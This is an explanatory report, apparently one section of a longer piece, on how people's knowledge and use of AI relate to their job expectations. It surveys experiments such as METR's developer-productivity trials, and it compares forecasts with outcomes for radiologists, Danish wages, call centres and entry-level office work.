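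If men also rate their understanding of AI more highly, the difference between the sexes could create a correlation between self-rated understanding and optimism, but only a small one. If being male correlated at .2 with each, for example, this alone would produce a correlation of .2 × .2 = .04 between them. In Tully's Study 3, men did better on the test (.21) and used AI slightly more (.10), which would produce a very small positive correlation between knowledge and use. The actual correlation was negative, so sex can't explain it.

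People's jobs could matter more, because they affect both what people learn about AI and what they stand to lose from it. A data analyst may use AI every week, feel that she understands it and expect a pay rise. A call-centre worker may have had no training in AI and hear that his team will be cut next. They could differ in this way even if neither knows more than the other about where the job market is heading. To find out how much of the link comes from jobs, researchers would have to compare people who do the same work and face the same risk.

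### Hope may come before knowledge

People who are hopeful about AI also have more reason to learn about it. The study of nursing students found a correlation of .22 between their "knowledge level" and the benefits they saw in AI. It attributes this to students seeing more benefits as they become better informed, though it acknowledges that the link is modest. The same correlation would also appear if excitement about AI came first and led students to watch videos about it and try out chatbots.

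The same applies to negative links. People who distrust chatbots may read about how they go wrong and then do well on tests that ask about this, as the Israeli test did. Tully and colleagues acknowledge that their studies can't show what would happen if people learned more, because they measured people's knowledge without changing it. To find out, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen group about AI and see whether their expectations changed.

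## Experiments that change what people know or use

In one experiment, professionals who tried ChatGPT became both more excited and more concerned about AI's effect on their occupation, but neither change was visible two weeks later. Hearing facts about automation made workers less worried in one experiment and more worried in another, depending on the fact.

Experiments like these can show whether learning about AI or using it changes people's expectations. A correlation could arise just because hopeful people are more likely to seek out AI or information about it. If a hospital draws lots among nurses who sign up for a course on AI, so that half take it now and half next year, the two groups should start out about equally hopeful and similar in age, pay and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Any later difference must come from the course or from chance, and researchers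 can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

Researchers usually express these effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. If a message lowers worry by 0.15 standard deviations, about 56 of every 100 people who read it will be less worried than the average person who didn't. If the message had no effect, the number would be 50.

### Using AI

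In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 professionals in early 2023, including marketers, consultants and managers. About two-thirds had never used ChatGPT. Everyone did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT and were told they could use it on the second. The others signed up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for something.

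ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised the quality of the work by 18%, as judged by other professionals. A third of people submitted its text unedited, and most of those who edited it spent two minutes or less doing so.

The participants had just watched software do part of their job, which is a reason for both excitement and concern. On average, both increased, and overall optimism rose by 0.2 standard deviations. With a sample this size, the true effect on optimism could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.4. The averages don't show whether the same people became more excited and more concerned, or some became excited and others concerned.

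When Noy and Zhang surveyed people again after two weeks and after two months, the differences in feeling had disappeared. They conclude that people had been reacting to their first encounter with the technology.

Another explanation is that the two groups no longer differed much in their use of ChatGPT. During the experiment, the share using it was at least 60 percentage points higher in one group than in the other. Two months later, 42% of the first group and 27% of the second had used it at work in the past week, a gap of 15 points. If using ChatGPT still made people as optimistic as it had at first, a gap a quarter as large would produce a quarter of the effect, or 0.05 standard deviations. A survey of fewer than 400 people would almost certainly not detect an effect that small. So the experiment shows that one session with ChatGPT doesn't make people more optimistic in a lasting way,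 but it can't show whether regular use does.

Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024), in *Dear Diary*, studied regular use, though only for three weeks. In summer 2023 they randomly divided engineers at a large software company who had little or no experience with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. One group got Copilot and the other agreed to work without AI. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

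The engineers who got Copilot came to like AI coding tools more (from 2.72 to 3.61 on a five-point scale) and to find them more useful (from 2.93 to 3.51). Their trust in the tools did not change significantly, and neither did their agreement with the statement "I cannot be replaced by AI". At the start, 65% of engineers had agreed with that statement.

Butler and colleagues compared each group's answers before and after the three weeks, but didn't compare the changes in the two groups. Without that comparison, a change that happened in both groups can look like a benefit of using AI. For example, engineers with Copilot became more confident that they had unique technical skills, rising from 4.22 to 4.46, but engineers without Copilot rose from 4.23 to 4.46, so Copilot probably didn't cause the increase.

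The rise in liking may also be overstated. About a quarter of the engineers assigned to Copilot never used it, and the researchers left them out. Some of them probably expected little from it, so excluding them makes the group look more favourable. That left 35 engineers with Copilot and 29 without, too few to reliably detect a difference between the groups smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations. The study could therefore have missed a fair-sized change in how replaceable engineers felt.

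The researchers also asked how AI tools had affected people's feelings about their work. They report that 66% of developers described a change and that 38% of the written answers described none, figures that add up to more than 100%. Some engineers felt less threatened, while one wrote that Copilot showed companies would need fewer developers. Most of the 88 written answers must have come from people other than the 35 new users, so random assignment can't show what caused the changes those people described.

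### Telling workers about automation

*The End of Work Feels Near* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2024) surveyed 5,147 American and German workers and jobseekers in early 2019. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, and only about 10% expected it to reduce unemployment. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that new technology can create jobs as well as destroy them, and that a study of several countries had found no overall job losses from robots.

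Worry about national unemployment was 0.15 standard deviations lower in this group than in a group that heard nothing. The message reduced this worry among people who had been pessimistic or neutral about technology, but not among optimists, who probably already believed something like it. Worry about people's own jobs didn't change significantly. The correlation between the two worries was below .1, so a change in one gave little reason to expect a change in the other.

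In *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023) found the opposite effect when they gave people a different fact. They surveyed 3,012 employed Germans in 2022 and asked what share of the core tasks in their occupation could be done by machines. They then told a randomly chosen group the share that experts had estimated.

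Two-thirds of the workers underestimated the share of their occupation's tasks that machines could do. In occupations where that share was at least half, the median guess was 30% and the median expert figure was 75%. Learning the expert figure made workers more concerned about their professional future, by about 0.1 standard deviations overall and 0.16 in these occupations. In other occupations, the effect was close to zero.

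The two results are compatible. A bank clerk who read both messages could become calmer about unemployment in Germany and more worried about her own job. In each experiment, people moved towards what the researchers told them, so those who had been gloomier than the evidence warranted became more hopeful, and those who had been calmer became more worried. The deficit model predicts only the increase in hope, because it assumes that uninformed people are too pessimistic.

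The effect of information therefore depends on which facts researchers choose, and the evidence on automation is mixed. Lergetporer and colleagues note that most studies find no effect of robots on total employment, but that one found job and wage losses across local labour markets in the United States. If Arntz and colleagues had told people about that study, people would probably have become more worried. The expert figures also don't measure the risk of losing a job. Even if machines can do 75% of an occupation's tasks, employers may keep the workers and give them other work.

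Both experiments measured opinions soon after people read the message, so some people may have repeated what they had just been told. The result for workers in highly automatable occupations is harder to explain this way, because they were given only a percentage and had to decide for themselves whether to worry about it.

### Describing AI as if it were a person

Critics of AI coverage argue that describing software in human terms, such as saying that chatbots "think", makes people afraid for their jobs. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this claim on American adults, keeping 815 who passed a reading test. Most read seven or eight pages explaining either chatbot technology or the systems that recommend films and products. Half of these people read a version that described the technology in human terms, and half read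 a version that did not.

Before and after reading, everyone answered six questions about AI replacing people. Some were about whether AI would be as good as human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, and others were about whether people would prefer AI to humans in those jobs. The human-like language made little or no difference to the combined answers. The one possible exception was in how people who read about chatbots rated AI's future ability as a teacher, but the evidence was weak.

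Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society, but their combined answers about replacement hardly changed. Hou and colleagues calculate that the data were about seven times as likely if those answers had not changed as if they had changed in the way specified in advance. People's general view of AI can apparently change without affecting their expectations about work.

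Opposite changes may cancel out in the combined score, however. Someone frightened by the articles might decide that AI will soon outperform doctors, which would raise her score, and also that she would never want to be treated by it, which would lower her score. Hou and colleagues also compared this group's answers only before and after reading, not with another group's answers.

### Changing beliefs without changing behaviour

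In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed 18,000 workers in Denmark across 11 occupations, including teachers, journalists and accountants. They told a random group which of their tasks experts thought ChatGPT could do in half the time. The information was about saving time, not job prospects, but the study tracked both beliefs and behaviour.

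| Experiment | First effect on beliefs | Beliefs later | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | More excitement, concern and optimism | No difference after two weeks or two months | More use of ChatGPT at work, still visible after two months |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Changed estimates of time savings | Still changed after two weeks | No change in use of ChatGPT over two weeks |
| Arntz and colleagues | Less worry about national unemployment | Unclear after four weeks | No average change in donations to charity |
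| Lergetporer and colleagues | More worry about professional future | Not measured | No change in requests for information about training |

In the first experiment, trying ChatGPT changed what people did for at least two months, but its effect on their feelings disappeared. In the second, expert estimates changed what Danish workers believed for at least two weeks but had no effect on how much they used ChatGPT.

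Practical obstacles probably explain much of the difference. Among Danish workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took but didn't plan to use it, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted it. Fewer than 9% cited fear of becoming redundant or dependent on the technology. Showing workers the expert estimates removed none of these obstacles. But Noy and Zhang's participants had already opened an account and practised on a realistic task. The Danish message also closed only about 15% of the gap between workers' estimates and the experts', so it was unlikely to change their behaviour much.

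Using ChatGPT doesn't seem to have taught Danish workers much about how useful it could be either. Workers who had used it estimated that it could halve their time on 32.6% of their tasks, compared with 30.6% among those who hadn't. The workers weren't randomly assigned to use it, but the small gap gives little support to the idea that users are hopeful because they have seen what AI can do.

The German workers' plans did change. Those who learned how automatable their occupation was rated their chance of doing at least 120 hours of further training within two years 2.3 percentage points higher than those who weren't told, whose average was 40.7%. They rated their chance of retraining for another occupation 3.4 points higher, compared with an average of 27.1%. But they were no more likely to ask for information about courses and funding when the researchers offered it. Nobody checked whether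 they later did any training. As in Denmark, workers named obstacles that information about automation couldn't remove, such as money (45%) and lack of employer support (45%).

Employers responded similarly. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), information about automation raised the share of German tax advisers' firms planning further staff training by about five percentage points, from 76%. This result, too, concerns plans rather than training received.

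Arntz and colleagues contacted their American participants again after four weeks. Those who had read that robots caused no overall job losses had not gone back to their earlier views. But the researchers suspect that something influenced the comparison group in the meantime, so they couldn't tell whether the effect had lasted.

### Teaching people how AI works

None of these experiments tested whether understanding AI changes what people expect from it. A worker can learn that machines could do 75% of her tasks without learning anything about how the machines do them. Hou and colleagues came closest, since their participants read explanations of AI and answered questions about them. But everyone in the main comparison read one of two versions of an explanation, so the comparison shows the effect of the different wording but not the effect of what both versions taught.

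Surveys of people who have taken courses can't replace experiments. In Yang and colleagues' survey of Chinese nurses, AI training was associated with both confidence and anxiety, but hospitals may have trained the nurses whose work was about to change most, so the training may not be the cause.

A better trial would randomly assign workers to a course on AI or to an equally long course on something else. The second course matters because workers may feel more secure in their jobs when their employer pays for any training. Everyone would take a test of AI knowledge, rate their own understanding, and say what they expect for their own job, their profession and jobs nationwide. They would repeat all three some months later. If the course raised self-ratings and optimism but not test scores, the optimism would more likely come from feeling informed than from knowing more about AI.

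A test of the course would also have to separate the effect of knowing about AI from the effect of using it. Many courses on AI have people practise with a chatbot, and Noy and Zhang's results show that practice alone can change people's feelings for a while. Including a third group that practised without lessons would show how much the lessons added.

Such a trial would need a lot of people. Suppose the course raised test scores by half a standard deviation, and each standard deviation of extra knowledge changed optimism by 0.3 standard deviations. The course would then change optimism by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 standard deviations. Arntz and colleagues cite a minimum of 700 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. If each standard deviation of knowledge changed optimism by only 0.1, the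 effect would be a third as large and the trial would need nine times as many people, about 6,300 per group.

Tully and colleagues found that people who know more about AI are mostly less willing to use it. This gives little idea of how such a trial would turn out, because the result could also depend on what the course taught. A course on how quickly chatbots have improved might persuade a translator to look for other work, while one on their mistakes might reassure her.

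## Expectations checked against what happened

Programmers in a 2025 experiment expected AI to speed up their work and afterwards believed it had, but it had slowed them down. The experiment is one of the few that recorded what people expected from AI and then measured its effect. Most expectations about jobs concern the years ahead, so only a handful can be checked so far.

### How fast programmers felt, and how fast they were

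METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran the experiment from February to June 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report that 16 experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task, so they couldn't save the easy tasks for it.

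The table shows what each forecast would mean for a task that takes an hour without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% | 37 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 37 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 |

The measured result is imprecise because the study had only 16 developers. The interval runs from 2% to 39% slower, and even a 2% slowdown is far from what anyone forecast.

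Expertise in AI did not make the forecasts more accurate. The machine-learning experts missed by 57 percentage points, compared with 43 for the developers, even though they came from leading AI companies and universities, knew the design of the study and could earn at least $50 for an accurate answer. The developers had some sense of which tasks would take longer, since their forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about .6 with the time the tasks took, but they misjudged how AI would affect that time.

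Screen recordings suggest why the work may have felt faster. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. Some said working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

The slowdown was measured in early 2025, in an unusual setting. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced. They worked on projects they already knew well, averaging over a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues say that AI could have sped up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

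METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

The true gains were probably larger. Participants had to do about half their tasks without AI, and some of the most enthusiastic AI users refused to take part. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

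Developers may have had some idea of where AI would help. The blog post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

People's own estimates are still much higher than anything METR has measured. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would cut the time for a task by two-thirds. Better tools and the missing enthusiasts could account for part of the difference. But METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in the value of their work. It could inspect public results from only two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain.

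METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. They may do different work, or they may have overcorrected after reading their employer's research. METR leans towards a third explanation, that staff gave more accurate answers because they knew how far people had overestimated AI's help before. If so, knowing how AI works, as the machine-learning experts of 2025 did, is less useful here than knowing how badly people judge its effect on their own work.

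### Radiologists, ten years after the warning

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who later won a Nobel prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, Hinton thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

The ten years have passed, and the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, according to an economist interviewed for *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay was $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. In May 2026 there were 7,469 vacancies, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days.

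Hinton was more accurate about the software. American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, although that shows wide use and not that the software outperforms radiologists. Hinton has since said that the prediction was only about analysing images, but the advice to stop training radiologists was about jobs.

Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, and some carry out procedures. The American public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so a hospital that replaced its radiologists with better software would lose that income. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage have also raised demand for healthcare. The growth in the number of radiologists therefore doesn't show that AI created work for them, because it might have been faster without AI.

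Radiologists judged their own prospects better than Hinton did. Few of those surveyed in 2019 expected full replacement, and in the European Society of Radiology's 2018 survey, 76% expected the number of jobs to stay the same or grow over the next five to ten years. The respondents were mostly European, so American figures are only a loose test of their forecasts. Still, the hopeful radiologists were closer to right than the worried ones, and they knew more than Hinton about radiology but not about AI.

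This is only one profession, and people remember it because the prediction failed visibly, so it can't show how often AI experts are wrong about jobs.

By contrast, many of the British novelists in Collett's survey said that AI had already reduced their income, but they can't easily tell how much of that work they would have lost without AI. Earnings records for a language occupation would be a stronger test. Transcription would be a good choice because S&P Global (2025) describes it as particularly sensitive to AI.

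### What reached Danish workers' pay

In Denmark, researchers can link what workers say about AI to official records of their pay and hours. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) does this for 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, using survey answers from 25,000 workers and records up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose AI users' pay rose by 6% over two years and similar non-users' pay rose by 5%. The estimated effect is one percentage point, even if the users earned far more to begin with. The estimate is wrong if the two groups' pay would have grown at different rates without AI.

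Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours for individual workers or whole workplaces. The revised abstract of their research, then titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, rules out effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for early-career workers, heavy users and workers who reported large gains from AI.

So a worker who felt she had gained a lot from AI did not see that gain in her pay. Unlike the programmers, she may still have been right. She may have saved time and spent it on other tasks, in which case her employer got the benefit. The first version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) put the average time saved at 3%, or about an hour in a 37-hour week, and found that little of the gain reached wages.

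An hour a week is also much less than Danish workers had thought possible. In the researchers' earlier survey, workers who had used ChatGPT estimated that it could halve the time needed for about a third of their tasks. If all tasks took equally long, that would save 16% of their working time, five times the average saving.

Up to the end of 2024, Danes who expected AI to change neither their pay nor their hours were closer to right than the optimists or the pessimists. Work did change, however. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) describes new duties, such as overseeing AI, and a tendency for AI users to move into better-paid occupations, though too few moved to change average earnings. The records end before AI agents came into wide use.

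American data are less encouraging. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in occupations that use AI heavily, but they detected no effect on employment. They work for Apollo, an investment firm, and measured AI use from conversations with Claude. The fall was largest among low-paid workers, whose wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown may be unrelated to AI.

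Lergetporer and colleagues found that German workers in highly automatable occupations were far less worried than expert estimates warranted. But the Danish records show little change in pay and hours in exposed occupations, so a German clerk who underestimated how much of the job could be automated could still have been right to expect the same salary two years later.

### Call centres and offices

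The figures give more support to people who worried about call-centre jobs. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts worldwide call-centre employment in October 2026 at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the company's figures for 70 quarters since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

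The decline began in rich countries, around the time AI chatbots spread. Timing alone is weak evidence, but Revelio also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. Employment in the two had grown together before ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, call-centre employment stalled or shrank while the other jobs kept growing, which a general economic slowdown wouldn't explain.

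The Philippines seems to contradict this. Its contact centres and related services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of almost 4%, according to industry figures in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026). *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes overseas call-centre employment as "still skyrocketing". But in the United States, the official count of customer service representatives fell from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 (Contact Center Pipeline, 2026).

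These figures could all be right if companies are cutting call-centre jobs at home and moving some of the remaining work to Manila. A dismissed agent in Ohio might blame a chatbot for the loss of a job that went to a lower-paid worker, with or without a chatbot. The Straits Times article cites a study in which AI helped support staff resolve 15% more problems an hour. If the number of problems stayed the same, a company would need 13% fewer hours of work. Or it could cut its prices and win enough new business to keep everyone.

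The evidence on American office jobs is more disputed. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs are ones that would have been added if the old trend had continued, so their number depends on how well that trend describes what would have happened without AI.

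The report's researchers say companies are mostly holding back on hiring, not laying people off. They name higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree as other possible causes. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) adds that the cuts started long before AI threatened jobs on a large scale.

The best evidence for AI's role concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records up to September 2025 and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers remained stable. The result held when they controlled for shocks that hit a whole company, such as higher borrowing costs, and when they excluded technology firms. That makes high interest rates and a slump in the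 technology industry less likely explanations, though Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, still counts the technology slump among the possible causes of graduates' difficulties in the job market.

A June 2026 assessment by Yale's Budget Lab, which the Straits Times article also cites, found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment. Both results can be true because workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. Even core white-collar jobs make up only about a fifth of American employment, according to Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026), and overall unemployment was 4.3%.

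If AI is part of the cause, workers have been right about who would be hurt. In SurveyMonkey's May 2026 survey, far more of them said AI was taking opportunities from entry-level workers than from senior ones.

Employers predicted more cuts than they made. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites two surveys by the consultancy McKinsey. In the first, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In a survey a year later, 14% said it had, though the two surveys may not have covered the same companies.

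Employers' expectations can also affect jobs before AI does. One economist told S&P Global that companies were investing heavily in the hope of replacing workers soon, and that this spending "might be displacing hiring". If so, a graduate could miss out on a job because of a forecast about AI, even if the forecast is wrong.

Few workers say they have lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, which the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had gained a promotion or other advancement related to it.

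If the 3% figure holds for the whole American workforce, that is nearly five million people. But in Gallup's February 2026 survey, 18% thought they were likely to lose their job to AI or automation within five years. For all of them to be right, losses would have to run at about four times the pace Dixon's survey implies. His question doesn't count people who missed out on a job because of AI, and some people may not know why they lost their job.

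### Expectations that have not come due

| Expectation | Whose | Due |
|---|---|---|
| AI will make my work 2.5 times as valuable | Median technical worker in METR's survey | March 2027 |
| AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2030 |
| AI or automation is likely to eliminate my job | 18% of American employees | February 2031 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the country | 64% of Americans in 2024, 71% in 2026 | 2044 and 2046 |

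Amodei, who made that prediction in 2025, also warned of unemployment between 10% and 20%, but has more recently argued that AI may expand some kinds of work. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since published three scenarios for the American job market. Scenarios and statements that something "could" happen are hard to score, because they aren't strictly wrong if nothing happens.

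Answers to Pew's question will also be hard to score, even in 2044, because Pew asked whether AI will lead to fewer jobs, not just whether there will be fewer. Population growth could raise the number of jobs even if AI kept it lower than it would otherwise have been. Economists would have to estimate how many jobs there would have been without AI, and they already disagree about that for the missing office jobs.
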